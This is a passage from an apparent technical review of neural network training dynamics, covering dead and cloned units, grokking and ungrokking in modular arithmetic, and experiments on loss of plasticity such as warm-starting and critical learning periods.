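The other kind of trap involves duplicated, or cloned, units, and Joudaki and colleagues' condition for it is weaker than identical weights. They sort the units into blocks. For every pair of connected blocks, all receiving units must get the same total weight from the sending block, and all sending units must give the same total weight to the receiving block. The units in a block then have the same activity and the same error signal on every input, so all the weights between two blocks receive the same gradient. For example, if units P and Q always have equal activity, and they feed unit R with weights 0.9 and 0.1 and unit S with weights 0.1 and 0.9, then R and S behave identically. If later layers also treat R and S alike, every step changes all four weights by the same amount,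 so the totals stay equal. When every hidden unit has one twin, the gradient can change a weight matrix between hidden layers in only a quarter of the usual number of independent directions.

The result also holds for momentum and Adam if the clones' stored averages start out equal. Joudaki and colleagues exclude weight decay because they think it could break some of the symmetry. But decay that shrinks all weights by the same factor leaves equal totals equal, so it does not separate clones.

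Gradient descent can separate two units with equal activity if their outgoing weights differ. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the copies of a duplicated unit split its outgoing weights unequally, the gradient on each copy's incoming weights is proportional to its share. If E's outgoing weights were 0.9 and 0.1, its output would be the same, but the first unit's incoming weights would receive nine times the gradient of the second's, and the two units would differ after one step.

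To test the cloning theorem, Joudaki and colleagues trained several types of network on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, for 20 passes through the data. They then doubled each network's width by copying its units and trained it for another 500 passes. With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD, which uses small random batches), the clones in fully connected networks stayed clones. With Adam, they stayed clones in both fully connected networks and vision transformers.

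Those clones were made to be exact copies. To see whether ordinary training produces similar units, the same researchers trained networks on 40 successive five-way image tasks. The share of dead or duplicate units rose as training accuracy fell, although the pattern varied with the type of network. The researchers counted a unit as dead if it was silent on more than 95 per cent of inputs, and two units as duplicates if the cosine similarity of their activity exceeded 0.95. But a unit that responds to 4 per cent of inputs still learns from them, and the duplicate count ignores outgoing weights. The results therefore link poorer learning to units that resemble the traps, but do not show that the networks were trapped.

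### How networks come close to the traps

According to *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (Norton, 2026), ReLU units are likely to die under two conditions. The first is that a layer's inputs lie far from zero compared with how much they vary, so a unit with random weights is usually on for all of them or off for all of them. The second, for which the evidence is weaker, is a large update step. Adam changes each weight by up to about the learning rate, and these changes can add up across a unit's inputs. With 3,136 inputs of size about 1 and a learning rate of 0.001, one step could shift the unit's weighted sum by about 3.

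Norton tested the first condition on agents that learn the video game Pong with fixed random weights in their early layers. Subtracting the average screen from every screen raised the number of live units in the next layer from 3–6 to 59–63 out of 64. All agents trained with the subtraction reached a training score of 18 within 5 million steps, while none trained without it did so in 50 million. In Breakout, the subtraction also kept more units alive but did not clearly improve scores. In an earlier study, Norton's Pong agents reached expert play with only 3 to 8 live units, after very long training. Most of these comparisons rest on single runs.

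Random batches can also move a network towards states that gradient descent cannot leave. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin et al., 2023) studies two kinds, in which all of a unit's weights vanish or two units become identical. Near such a state, the random part of each step is roughly proportional to the distance from it, so the noise multiplies that distance by a random factor. If the factor is 1.5 or 0.6 with equal chance, the average distance grows by 5 per cent a step, but a typical distance shrinks, because 1.5 × 0.6 is 0.9. SGD can therefore settle at a saddle point or even a local maximum of the loss. The effect is stronger with higher learning rates and smaller batches.

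Joudaki and colleagues claim more broadly that the tendencies that help a network generalize on a fixed task also steer it into the traps. For frozen units, they prove that a nonlinear activation reduces partial correlations between features and so raises the effective rank. The strength of this effect depends on the activation's shape. By their formula, a ReLU with zero bias and normally distributed inputs has a strength of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 and is off for half its inputs. With a bias of −2, the strength rises to 0.83, but the unit is off for 98 per cent of its inputs. For clones, they point to neural collapse, the tendency of features from the same class to converge late in training. They argue that the rank can then settle only if correlations between features approach 0, 1 or −1, and a correlation of 1 means duplicated features.

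The paper supports this claim only in part. The theorem concerns a single layer with given weights and does not describe gradient descent, so it gives no reason to expect training to reach the bias of −2. The two arguments also depend on opposite pressures, since frozen units come from raising the rank and clones from lowering it. The experiments on successive tasks report training accuracy, so they cannot show that networks which generalize better lose more plasticity. Chen and colleagues offer some independent support by showing that, in a linear model that learns from a simpler one, collapse towards fewer independent units can improve generalization.

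### What lets a network escape

Whether a small push frees a network depends on how the loss curves in the directions that lead out of the trap. Training undoes the push if the loss curves upwards in all of them, and amplifies it if the loss curves downwards in all of them. If the loss curves upwards in some and downwards in others, the result depends on the direction of the push. Joudaki and colleagues do not prove which case is typical, but their experiments suggest that at many traps the loss curves downwards in at least one of these directions.

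In fully connected networks, a single step with random noise of relative size 0.01 was enough for exact clones to start separating, and stronger noise generally sped this up. Vision transformers left the cloned state after a small perturbation but stayed close to it. Dropout, which turns off random units at each step, also separated clones because it affected each one differently, but on a slowly changing regression task its effect was mixed or even harmful.

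A frozen unit is harder to free with noise. In D, the bias would have to drift from −5 to above 0, which takes on the order of 250,000 random steps of size 0.01. Dropout cannot free it because silencing other units gives it no gradient.

Normalization is mainly useful for prevention. The networks that Joudaki and colleagues trained with batch or layer normalization generally developed fewer dead and duplicate units, but normalization alone did not separate existing clones. Normalization can also sometimes revive a dead unit. *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning* shows that when normalization comes before the ReLU, a dead unit's weighted sum still affects the scale of the whole layer, so the unit receives a small gradient through the layer's other units. Plain gradient descent can do little with this gradient, but Adam rescales small gradients and may revive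 the unit. If normalization comes after the ReLU, the gradient remains zero.

A penalty that acts directly on the weights can also move a dead unit's weights. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) uses one that pushes units' incoming weight vectors towards being perpendicular to each other and of length 1. This can rotate a dead unit back into use, but isn't guaranteed to. Other methods reset dead units. Joudaki and colleagues leave open whether a network that has escaped this state can learn as well as one with fresh random weights.

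### Units that are slow but not stuck

Ordinary training more often produces units that are nearly identical or nearly silent. The theorems do not determine how long these take to recover.

Whether gradient descent can separate two nearly identical units can depend on the batch size. In *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two ReLU units on one task that aligned them and then on another that required them to separate. When the angle δ between two units is small, one is active and the other inactive on only a fraction δ/π of the inputs. At an angle of 0.0001 radians, that is about one input in 31,000, so most small batches contain none. On all other inputs, both units receive the same random update, while weight decay keeps shrinking the angle.

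Gradient descent on the average over all inputs separated the units from all 64 starting points because that average includes the rare cases. SGD with batches of 16 also separated them from all 64 after 100,000 steps of training on the first task, but from only 7 after 400,000 steps. More steps on the second task could not make up for small batches, because the informative inputs kept getting rarer. At an angle of 0.0001 and a learning rate of 0.01, increasing the batch size from 1 to 64 raised the recovery rate from 8 to 94 per cent. Each unit was active on half the inputs throughout, so counting dead units would not have revealed the problem. The proof covers only two units, and in a wider network other units might compensate.

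A unit with a smooth activation can learn very slowly without freezing completely. The slope of tanh is 1 at a summed input of 0 and about 0.00018 at a summed input of 5, so plain gradient descent still changes the incoming weights at 5, but about 5,500 times more slowly. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) compared activations by the width of the region where the slope is below 0.001. Those with wider regions failed more often to recover from saturation, with a correlation of 0.84. Dormant units may also still be learning.

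A unit can also receive a full gradient and still contribute little. A ReLU that is on for every input, like D's first unit on inputs from 0 to 1, acts as a linear unit and adds no bend to the function. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) calls these "zombie" units. Within a training run, the number of zombie units correlated with performance much more strongly than the number of dead units in the last hidden layer did.

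## Training experiments on memorizing and generalizing solutions

A network keeps changing if training continues after it has fitted its training data. The gradient becomes small but rarely reaches zero, weight decay keeps shrinking the weights, and over many thousands of steps training can replace one way of fitting the data with another. Researchers have studied this mostly in small networks trained on arithmetic, where they can tell a memorizing solution from a generalizing one.

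### The discovery of grokking

Power and colleagues trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of tables for operations of the form a ∘ b = c. Each number appeared as an abstract symbol that gave the networks no clue to its meaning. The tables covered arithmetic modulo 97, several polynomials, and the composition of permutations of five objects. In the division run, where accuracy on unseen data jumped late, the validation loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before falling. Anyone who stopped training when the validation loss started to rise, a common practice, would have missed the generalization.

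Networks trained on less data took longer to generalize. When the training set held 25 to 30 per cent of the permutation table, removing 1 per cent of the data raised the median time to reach 99 per cent validation accuracy by 40 to 50 per cent. The time needed to fit the training data stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and tended to fall as the training set shrank. Over a range of dataset sizes, the networks still eventually reached 100 per cent validation accuracy. With much larger training sets, training and validation accuracy rose more or less together. On a few operations, such as x³ + xy² + y, the networks never generalized within the allotted steps, even with 95 per cent of the table.

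Of the training changes Power and colleagues tried, weight decay helped most, more than halving the data the networks needed compared with most alternatives. Decay towards the starting weights also helped, but slightly less than decay towards zero. The researchers concluded that small weights suit these tasks, but that this explains only part of the benefit.

### A solution that grows before test accuracy moves

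Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a grokked network does modular addition. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, with a weight decay of 1 and the whole training set used at every step. Training accuracy soon reached 100 per cent, but test accuracy came close to that only after around 10,000 steps.

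The network uses a handful of frequencies k, each with an angle w_k = 2πk/113, and places every number on a circle at w_k times that number. It then adds by rotating:

1. The embedding, which is the first layer, turns a and b into the sines and cosines of w_k a and w_k b.
2. The middle layers multiply these values in pairs and add or subtract the products, which by the school formulas for the sum of two angles gives the cosine and sine of w_k(a+b).
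3. The output layer gives each candidate answer c the score Σ cos(w_k(a+b−c)), summed over the frequencies.

For the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so every cosine equals 1. A single frequency would separate the answers badly. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. With k = 35 it scores −0.990, so its total across the two frequencies is 0.008, compared with 2 for the right answer.

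The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed used five frequencies. Deleting any one of them from its outputs raised the loss sharply, and deleting everything else lowered it by 70 per cent. Four more networks with different random starting weights used the same method, each with a different set of three or four frequencies. All five networks solved the task equally well with different weights.

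Once they knew the five key frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could look for the trigonometric method in earlier snapshots of the same run. They defined two losses to do this. They computed the restricted loss after removing everything but the key frequencies from the outputs, so it falls as the trigonometric method improves. They computed the excluded loss on the training data after removing only the key frequencies. Memorized answers are spread over many frequencies and should survive this removal, so the excluded loss rises as the network comes to depend on the trigonometric method.

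| | Memorization | Circuit formation | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 0 to 1,400 | 1,400 to 9,400 | 9,400 to 14,000 |
| Test loss | High | Flat | Drops suddenly |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |

Between steps 1,400 and 9,400, a phase called circuit formation, the network switched from memorized answers to the trigonometric method on the training examples, while the training and test losses hardly moved. Snapshots from steps 2,000 and 9,000 would have similar losses, though the second was about to generalize and the first was thousands of steps away. Test performance jumped during the next phase, cleanup, when weight decay removed the remaining memorized answers, which had been spoiling the outputs on unseen pairs. The sum of the squared weights fell smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup.

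The two losses are of limited use for forecasting because they rely on the frequencies of the finished network. Nanda and colleagues say that they cannot predict when the jump will come. In all five runs, memorization was complete by about step 1,400, but the later phases came at different times. Networks also find methods other than the circular one. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews later work in which changing the training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms. On addition modulo n, one-layer networks without attention used about n/2 frequencies, far more than one-layer transformers.

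### Three conditions for grokking

Nanda and colleagues showed the generalizing solution replacing the memorizing one but did not establish why this happens. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) proposed an explanation in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. A circuit, in their usage, is a mechanism inside a network that turns inputs into outputs. A network can contain both a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit, and its outputs are then a mixture of the two circuits' outputs.

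Their argument starts from the logits, the raw scores that a network gives to the possible answers. The usual loss for such tasks, cross-entropy, depends on how far the logit of the right answer leads the others:

$$L = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{k \neq y} e^{z_k - z_y}\Big),$$

where z_y is the logit of the right answer and the sum runs over the wrong ones. With 113 possible answers and a lead of 10 over each wrong one, the loss is about 0.005. Doubling all the logits changes no answer but cuts the loss to about 0.0000002. So once a network gets every training example right, it can always lower the loss further by scaling up its logits, which usually takes larger weights. Weight decay pushes the other way, and training settles where the two pressures balance.

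Efficiency, in this theory, is how little weight norm a circuit needs to produce logits of a given size. An efficient circuit gains more from growing and pays less for it, so at the balance point it is the stronger one. Varma and colleagues argue that three conditions together are sufficient for grokking:

1. Some circuits fit the training data and also generalize, while others only fit the training data.
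2. The generalizing circuit is more efficient than the memorizing one.
3. The generalizing circuit is slower to learn.

The memorizing circuit appears first and lowers the training loss. Once the generalizing circuit has formed, shifting weight norm to it gives the same logits with a smaller total norm, and test accuracy rises during the shift.

To check that the three conditions suffice, they simulated training with two fixed tables of answers, each multiplied by an adjustable strength. Each strength is a product of two weights, as in the two-weight network abx. One weight in each product starts at zero, and the other starts at 1 for the memorizing table and 0.005 for the generalizing one. Early growth is proportional to the square of the nonzero weight, so memorizing starts 40,000 times as fast. With all three conditions in place, the test loss fell late, as in grokking. When the generalizing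 table needed larger weights than the memorizing one to produce the same output, the test loss stayed high. When both tables learned at the same speed, there was no delay. The simulation shows only that the reasoning is consistent, because both tables were written in by hand.

They also proved a formula for how much of each circuit remains at the lowest total loss, assuming both give the same logits on the training data. The formula depends on κ, where multiplying a circuit's weights by c multiplies its logits by c to the power κ. If κ is 2 or more, only the more efficient circuit survives. If κ is below 2, both survive at unequal strengths. In the simulation, κ was 1.2 and the memorizing circuit needed twice the norm of the generalizing one, so by the formula the generalizing circuit should be 8 times as strong.

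The theory doesn't explain why generalizing circuits take longer to learn, which Varma and colleagues list as an open question. They suggest that large starting weights made these circuits slow to learn in Liu and colleagues' experiments on images, language and molecules, and that something else does so in modular arithmetic.

### Why memorizing gets more expensive with more data

When a new example is added to the dataset of a network trained with weight decay, the network can keep its weights as they are if it already answers the example correctly. If it answers wrongly, it needs additional weight norm to fit the example. A generalizing circuit always answers new examples correctly, while a memorizing circuit nearly always gets them wrong. The norm needed to memorize should therefore rise with the number of examples, while the norm needed to generalize should stay constant.

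In a made-up example, a generalizing circuit needs a squared weight norm of 40 to reach a certain logit, regardless of dataset size, while a memorizing circuit needs 0.02 per example to reach the same logit.

| Training examples | Memorizing (invented) | Generalizing (invented) | Cheaper solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 40 | Memorizing |
| 2,000 | 40 | 40 | Neither |
| 5,000 | 100 | 40 | Generalizing |

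In this illustration, the weight decay penalties on the two solutions are equal at 2,000 examples, which is the critical dataset size. Above it, weight decay favours the generalizing solution, and below it the memorizing one. Doubling the strength of the decay doubles both penalties, so the critical size stays at 2,000. Stronger decay also leaves both circuits with smaller logits, but this doesn't change the critical size either if it reduces both penalties by the same factor. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted that the critical size would not depend on the strength of weight decay, as long as there is some.

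To measure efficiency, they needed networks with only one kind of circuit. They used one-layer transformers of the same dimensions as Nanda and colleagues' and the same task, addition modulo 113. To get networks that only memorized, they gave the training pairs random labels, which leave no rule to learn. To get networks that generalized, they trained on large datasets and kept the networks in which the trigonometric method produced more than 95 per cent of the size of the logits. They then varied the weight decay, dataset size and random starting weights, and recorded the weight norm and the logit of the right answer at the end of each run.

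The results matched the prediction. For a given logit, memorizing networks needed a larger norm when they had more examples, and generalizing networks needed the same norm at every size. Runs that differed only in their random starting weights varied a lot, and the memorizing networks with the smallest norms had smaller norms than the generalizing ones. Random labels may also overstate the norm needed for memorizing. Varma and colleagues mention that networks sometimes memorize a + b and b + a as one fact, which random labels prevent. Accounting for this would change the dataset size at which memorizing and generalizing need the same norm, but the norm for memorizing would still grow with more examples.

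They also tracked the two circuits through one ordinary training run, using the part of the logits that fits the trigonometric method as a rough measure of the generalizing circuit. Training accuracy was perfect by step 200, when the weight norm was at its peak. By about step 1,500 the generalizing circuit contributed more to the right answer than the memorizing one, but the test loss began to fall only at step 3,500. The measure tends to overstate the generalizing circuit, so the true crossover may have come after step 1,500.

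### Ungrokking

If the amount of data determines which solution is more efficient, a network that has already generalized should stop doing so when it is trained further on less data. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on the complete addition table until the networks answered everything correctly, then continued training on a small part of the table and measured accuracy on the rest once training had converged. They repeated this for a range of dataset sizes and weight decays.

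Test accuracy stayed high when plenty of data remained and fell sharply to near zero when little did. Training accuracy stayed perfect throughout. The curves for different strengths of weight decay nearly coincided, as the theory had predicted. The same pattern appeared on other modular operations and on permutations, where accuracy often fell to nearly zero. On most of those tasks, the threshold also didn't change with weight decay.

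Varma and colleagues regard ungrokking as a special case of catastrophic forgetting, which usually involves new examples. In ungrokking, however, every example in the second stage had already appeared in the first, with the same correct answer. The network had also trained on the pairs later used to test it, but its accuracy on them still fell.

This account explains why low training loss did not stop networks from losing the general method. In the invented figures, a grokked network that continues training on 500 examples has a weight penalty of 40, while memorizing would produce the same logits with a penalty of 10. Gradient descent with weight decay can therefore keep lowering the total of loss and penalty by strengthening the memorized answers and letting the general method shrink.

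### Semi-grokking

Near the critical dataset size, neither solution has a clear advantage. Training might then end with one solution or a mixture of both, and the theory doesn't predict which. A mixture would produce a late rise in test accuracy that stops partway, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking.

Evenly matched circuits are difficult to produce. The wait for grokking grows very steeply as the dataset shrinks, and the critical size, which varies with the starting weights, is well below the smallest dataset on which anyone had shown grokking. The researchers therefore trained networks from 10 random starts at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, or 12 to 16 per cent of the table. They chose sizes somewhat above their estimate of the typical critical size, hoping that some starts would produce evenly matched circuits.

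At least 6 of the 200 runs clearly ended in semi-grokking, and one of them settled at 83 per cent test accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of steps and then generalized fully. In a run with 1,532 examples, which the researchers chose by hand, test accuracy rose to about 55 per cent at step 8 million and stayed there for 10 million steps. Then the weight norm suddenly dropped and accuracy rose to 100 per cent.

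Varma and colleagues suspect that such runs find several generalizing circuits in turn, each more efficient and slower to learn than the last. They also guess that many of the semi-grokked networks would have generalized completely with longer training. If so, an intermediate accuracy may be a long but temporary stage rather than a stable mixture. Six clear cases in 200 runs show that semi-grokking occurs, but they are weak evidence that the two circuits had reached a balance. In the 1,532-example run, test loss also rose at about step 32 million. The researchers could not explain this rise, and the critical dataset size does not account for such a late change on unchanged data.

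### What the next data decide

Two copies of a grokked network can be trained further, one on most of the addition table and the other on only 400 pairs from it. Both start with the same weights, and so with the same outputs, test accuracy, weight norm and tangent kernel. The results of Varma and colleagues suggest that the first copy will keep its generalization and the second will eventually lose it, or ungrok. Because the copies differ only in their later training data, no measurement of the network alone could have predicted which would ungrok. A forecast for a grokked network therefore has to compare the weight norm its current solution needs with the smallest weight norm an alternative would need to fit the new data.

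The critical dataset size reduces that comparison to a single number, but Varma and colleagues call it an "oversimplified concept" because the threshold also depends on the starting weights. Networks that started from fully grokked weights kept about 70 per cent test accuracy on 800 to 1,000 examples, while a network that started from random weights needed around 2,000 to reach a similar accuracy. With 1,000 examples, then, a network's earlier training may determine whether it generalizes. The figure for random weights comes from a single run that may not have finished changing, but a second result also suggests that the starting point matters. On small datasets, networks that started from grokked weights always reached a lower training loss than those that started from random weights, so training from random weights had evidently missed available solutions.

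Varma and colleagues speculate that generalizing circuits with different key frequencies have different efficiencies. If so, two grokked networks could both be perfect on the whole table, yet only one of them would ungrok at some dataset size. They did not test this directly, but they could do so by reducing the training data of many grokked networks step by step and comparing the dataset size at which each one ungroks with its weight norm.

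### Grokking without weight decay

The efficiency theory relies on weight decay, and the most famous example of grokking was trained without it. Power and colleagues normally used a weight decay of 1, but for their million-step runs, including the division example, they used Adam without weight decay to show how late generalization could begin. Nanda and colleagues, however, found that their networks grokked modular arithmetic only with weight decay or another form of regularization (pressure towards simpler solutions).

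Varma and colleagues argue that their explanation is incomplete rather than wrong. They suggest that another effect, possibly a tendency built into gradient descent, also favours the generalizing circuit, and that the speed of the change depends on the sum of this effect and weight decay. Grokking would then slow down as weight decay weakens but not disappear, which fits the observations. In 2023, however, this was a conjecture, as they had not identified or measured the other effect.

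Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, argue that networks without weight decay often fail to grok because of rounding error. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. When the right answer's logit leads by a large margin, the other terms in the sum are tiny by comparison. With a lead of 17, each wrong answer's term is about 0.00000004 times the right answer's. 32-bit arithmetic keeps only about seven significant digits, so adding such a term doesn't change the sum. The computed probability of the right answer is then exactly 1, the loss is 0 and the gradient on the right answer's logit vanishes. Prieto and colleagues call this state softmax collapse. In 64-bit arithmetic it happens at a lead of about 37.

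They trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. With enough data, test accuracy rose until collapse set in, then stopped improving. This halt came earliest in 16-bit arithmetic, later in 32-bit and latest in 64-bit. It also came sooner with less data, and when they trained on 40 per cent of the addition table, it came before test accuracy had improved at all. Judged by its accuracy, a network in this last condition looks like one that doesn't grok without weight decay. They also set the gradient for the right answer to zero by hand, which stopped generalization in much the same way.

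They then replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows only linearly, equal to x + 1 for positive x and 1/(1 − x) for negative x. With this change, called StableMax, their networks grokked on the standard tasks without any weight decay, while the weight norm rose substantially. Grokking therefore does not require a falling weight norm, although a falling norm could still be either a cause or an effect of grokking where it does occur. StableMax changes the shape of the loss as well as the rounding, so it tests the explanation less cleanly than changing the precision does. But higher precision only delayed the collapse, and at 40 per cent of the table even 64-bit arithmetic was not enough.

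The logits grow so large because, after a network fits its training data, most of each update goes into scaling them up. In many networks without bias terms, multiplying all the weights by a constant above 1 multiplies the logits too, which lowers the loss without changing any answer. Prieto and colleagues found that after this point the updates lined up closely with the weights themselves, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layers. They removed this part of the gradient by subtracting its projection on the weights θ:

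$$\nabla_{\perp} L = \nabla L - \frac{\theta \cdot \nabla L}{\theta \cdot \theta}\,\theta.$$

With this change, networks generalized without a long period of memorization first. A transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 by gradient descent reached 100 per cent test accuracy within 400 steps, again without weight decay. Because each of these steps is perpendicular to the weights, the weight norm cannot have fallen.

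On this view, weight decay helps because it pulls the weights back along the direction in which they would otherwise grow. At first, larger logits lower the loss by more than they raise the decay penalty, so the weights grow anyway. The remaining, useful parts of the gradient determine how the network changes only once these two effects balance, which accounts for the delay. How easily the network can memorize also matters. Prieto and colleagues made memorizing harder by replacing the usual input, which has a separate position for each of the 113 numbers, with random binary codes of length 14. Training and test accuracy then rose together without any regularization.

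The two explanations conflict less than they seem to. Prieto and colleagues cite a proof by Lyu and Li that, in networks whose outputs scale with their weights in this way, gradient descent keeps increasing the right answer's lead relative to the weight norm after fitting the data. That ratio is close to what Varma and colleagues mean by efficiency, and it can improve while the weight norm grows. This improvement could plausibly be the effect missing from Varma and colleagues' account, and softmax collapse would explain why it so often stops before the network generalizes. Power and colleagues' division run also fits, since it used half the table and Prieto and colleagues find that networks trained on larger datasets can generalize before collapse sets in.

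The evidence for ungrokking is harder to extend to training without weight decay. Varma and colleagues showed that the threshold is the same for different strengths of weight decay, but this does not establish what happens at zero. Prieto and colleagues' main experiments start from random weights, not from a grokked network whose data is then reduced. If their account is right, a grokked network that already fits its smaller dataset would, without weight decay, mostly scale up its logits until the gradient vanished, and could keep generalizing because nothing would push it to change. If instead Varma and colleagues' additional effect is strong enough, the network should still ungrok, only more slowly. Training a grokked network on a few hundred pairs without weight decay, in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, would help to distinguish these possibilities.

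## Training experiments on networks that lose the ability to learn

Grokking experiments keep the task fixed, or at most remove some of its data. To study plasticity, researchers change the data or the task and measure how well a trained network then learns. Many such experiments show that earlier training can impair later learning, but few compared networks that performed equally well before the change.

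### Two ways to measure plasticity

One method is to train a network on a long series of tasks and record its performance on each. If the tasks are equally hard on average, falling scores mean that the network is getting worse at learning. But earlier tasks can also teach the network features that help with later ones, so its scores show only the combined effect of these features and any loss of plasticity.

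The other method uses a probing task. The researcher copies the network partway through training, trains the copy on a held-out task for a fixed number of steps, records the final loss and discards the copy. The original network continues undisturbed. Lyle and colleagues define the plasticity of a set of weights θ as

$$P(\theta) = b - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta^*)\big],$$

where θ* are the weights after probing training that starts from θ, ℓ is the loss on the probing task, and the average runs over many such tasks. The baseline b is a reference loss, such as the loss from always guessing the average target. Plasticity loss is the change in P since the start of training, so b cancels out. If a fresh network reached a probing loss of 0.05 and the same network reached only 0.30 after long training, its plasticity would have fallen by 0.25 for any b.

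Their probing targets are close to random. They pass each input through a second network with random weights, multiply the output by 100,000 and take the sine. The copy then trains for 2,000 steps with the optimizer of its main task, which is long enough for a fresh network to learn the targets. They also add the trained network's average output to every target, because targets centred on zero would favour a fresh network, whose outputs are close to zero. The trained networks in their study learn from rewards, and their outputs drift away from zero as the rewards rise. This correction doesn't account for differences on individual inputs.

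Random targets have no pattern that could carry over to unseen data, so this probe measures only how well a network fits new training data. Lyle and colleagues also note that other targets might give different numbers.

### Failing to fit and failing to generalize

A network that loses plasticity may fail to fit new data, or it may fit them but generalize badly. Berariu, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) add a third form in *A study on the plasticity of neural networks*, in which the network still learns but needs more data or time. They study the failure to generalize and define the generalization gap as the difference in performance between a pretrained network and a fresh one, with no limit on training time. A probe with a fixed budget would miss this gap if both networks fitted their data equally fast.

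A single measure can also mislead in the other direction. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* reports how well simulated robots still learn late in training and how much the gap between their training and test performance has widened. On a humanoid robot, networks using one activation function earned no reward, so their gap was zero.

### Blurred images early in training

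The earliest of the founding experiments imitated childhood cataracts, which can permanently impair sight if surgery comes too late. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) first trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 photographs that they had blurred by shrinking them to 8 × 8 pixels and enlarging them back to 32 × 32. They then trained it on sharp images for 160 epochs (passes through the training data), as many as a control network received. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was up to three times the control's.

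They also blurred the images for 40 epochs at different points in training. The blur did the most damage at around epoch 30, while the network was still improving quickly, and little or none later. Turning the images upside down or shuffling the labels early in training caused no lasting harm.

Replacing the images with random noise did less damage than blurring them. After both networks switched to sharp images, the one first trained on blurred images performed worse, even though it had learned something about photographs and the one trained on noise had learned nothing. Achille and colleagues suggest that blurred images led the network to learn, wrongly, that photographs contain no fine detail.

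Achille and colleagues found similar but slower trends with a fixed learning rate. The early damage therefore doesn't seem to have persisted just because the learning rate, which fell by 3 per cent per epoch in the main experiment, became too low to correct it. They also found the effect with a residual network, with Adam, and with a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits.

When training on sharp images began, the control had fresh weights and the other network had already been trained on blurred images, so the two were not alike in any of the senses used here. The experiment shows that early training can have lasting effects, but not that these effects are undetectable from present performance.

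### Warm-starting

Blurred images come from a different distribution than sharp ones. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, removed this difference by dividing an image dataset at random into two halves. They trained a network on the first half until it converged, then continued training it on the whole dataset, a procedure called warm-starting. For comparison, they trained a second network on the whole dataset from random weights. The table gives some of the networks' accuracies on held-out images.

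| Network and optimizer | Images | Fresh start (%) | Warm start (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer residual network, SGD | CIFAR-10 | 56.2 | 51.7 |
| 18-layer residual network, Adam | CIFAR-10 | 78.0 | 74.4 |
| 18-layer residual network, Adam | CIFAR-100, with 100 classes | 41.4 | 35.0 |
| 18-layer residual network, Adam | SVHN, photographs of digits | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| Three-layer network, Adam | SVHN | 76.7 | 69.4 |
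| Logistic regression, SGD | CIFAR-10 | 40.5 | 39.6 |

Warm starting did little harm to logistic regression, whose loss has no separate local minima. The residual networks reached the same near-perfect training accuracy from warm and fresh starts, so the gap between them is in generalization. A few epochs on half the data were enough to cause damage. Ash and Adams tried every combination of four batch sizes and three learning rates. Some warm-started networks matched the fresh ones, but they took about as long to train, and their final weights had little correlation with their starting weights.

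Berariu and colleagues reproduced the gap with four optimizers. With Adam, 5 to 10 epochs of pretraining were enough to produce it, before the network had fitted the first half of the data. Moving gradually from half the data to all of it did not remove the gap, and adding the data in more stages made it larger. A learning rate ten times as high in the second stage narrowed the gap substantially. They hypothesize that a pretrained network already ignores irrelevant variation in the images, so its gradients are less noisy and it explores fewer solutions, but they say this needs further evidence.

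Lee, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Slow and Steady Wins the Race*, used a harsher first stage, with as little as a tenth of the data and up to half the labels random. They then trained each network on the complete, correctly labelled dataset. The warm-started networks again fitted the data almost perfectly but did worse on unseen images, especially when the first stage had less data or more random labels. Four methods designed to help networks keep fitting new data, including one that resets dormant units, lowered the training loss faster, but none improved test accuracy. Lee and colleagues conclude that the inability to fit new data mainly affects small networks after prolonged training, and that modern networks generally do not have this problem after a warm start.

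The warm network begins the second stage well ahead of the fresh one because it has already learned from half the data, and by the end of the stage both fit the training data equally well. Warm-starting experiments therefore show that a network that starts ahead can finish behind, but they do not compare networks that start out equal.

Ash and Adams came closer to a matched comparison when they shrank the warm network's weights and added a little random noise before the second stage. In a ReLU network with L layers and no biases or normalization, multiplying all the weights by λ multiplies the logits by λ to the power L, which changes the confidence but not the answers. With three layers and λ = 0.6, if the correct answer's logit leads each of nine wrong ones by 10, that lead shrinks to 2.16, and the loss on the example rises from about 0.0004 to 0.71. The shrunken, perturbed networks generalized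 as well as fresh ones and trained much faster.

The shrunken and unshrunken networks give the same answers with different confidence, so confidence alone could explain the difference in later learning. Shrinking only the last layer counts against this explanation, because it also lowers confidence and keeps the answers but did not close the gap. In the three-layer example, multiplying the last layer by 0.216 would give exactly the same function as multiplying every layer by 0.6. Training both versions on the same new data would directly test whether networks with the same function learn differently. The experiments of Ash and Adams give only indirect evidence of its result, because they mostly used a network with batch normalization, for which the two versions are not exactly equivalent, and because the added noise also changed the weights.

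### Thousands of tasks

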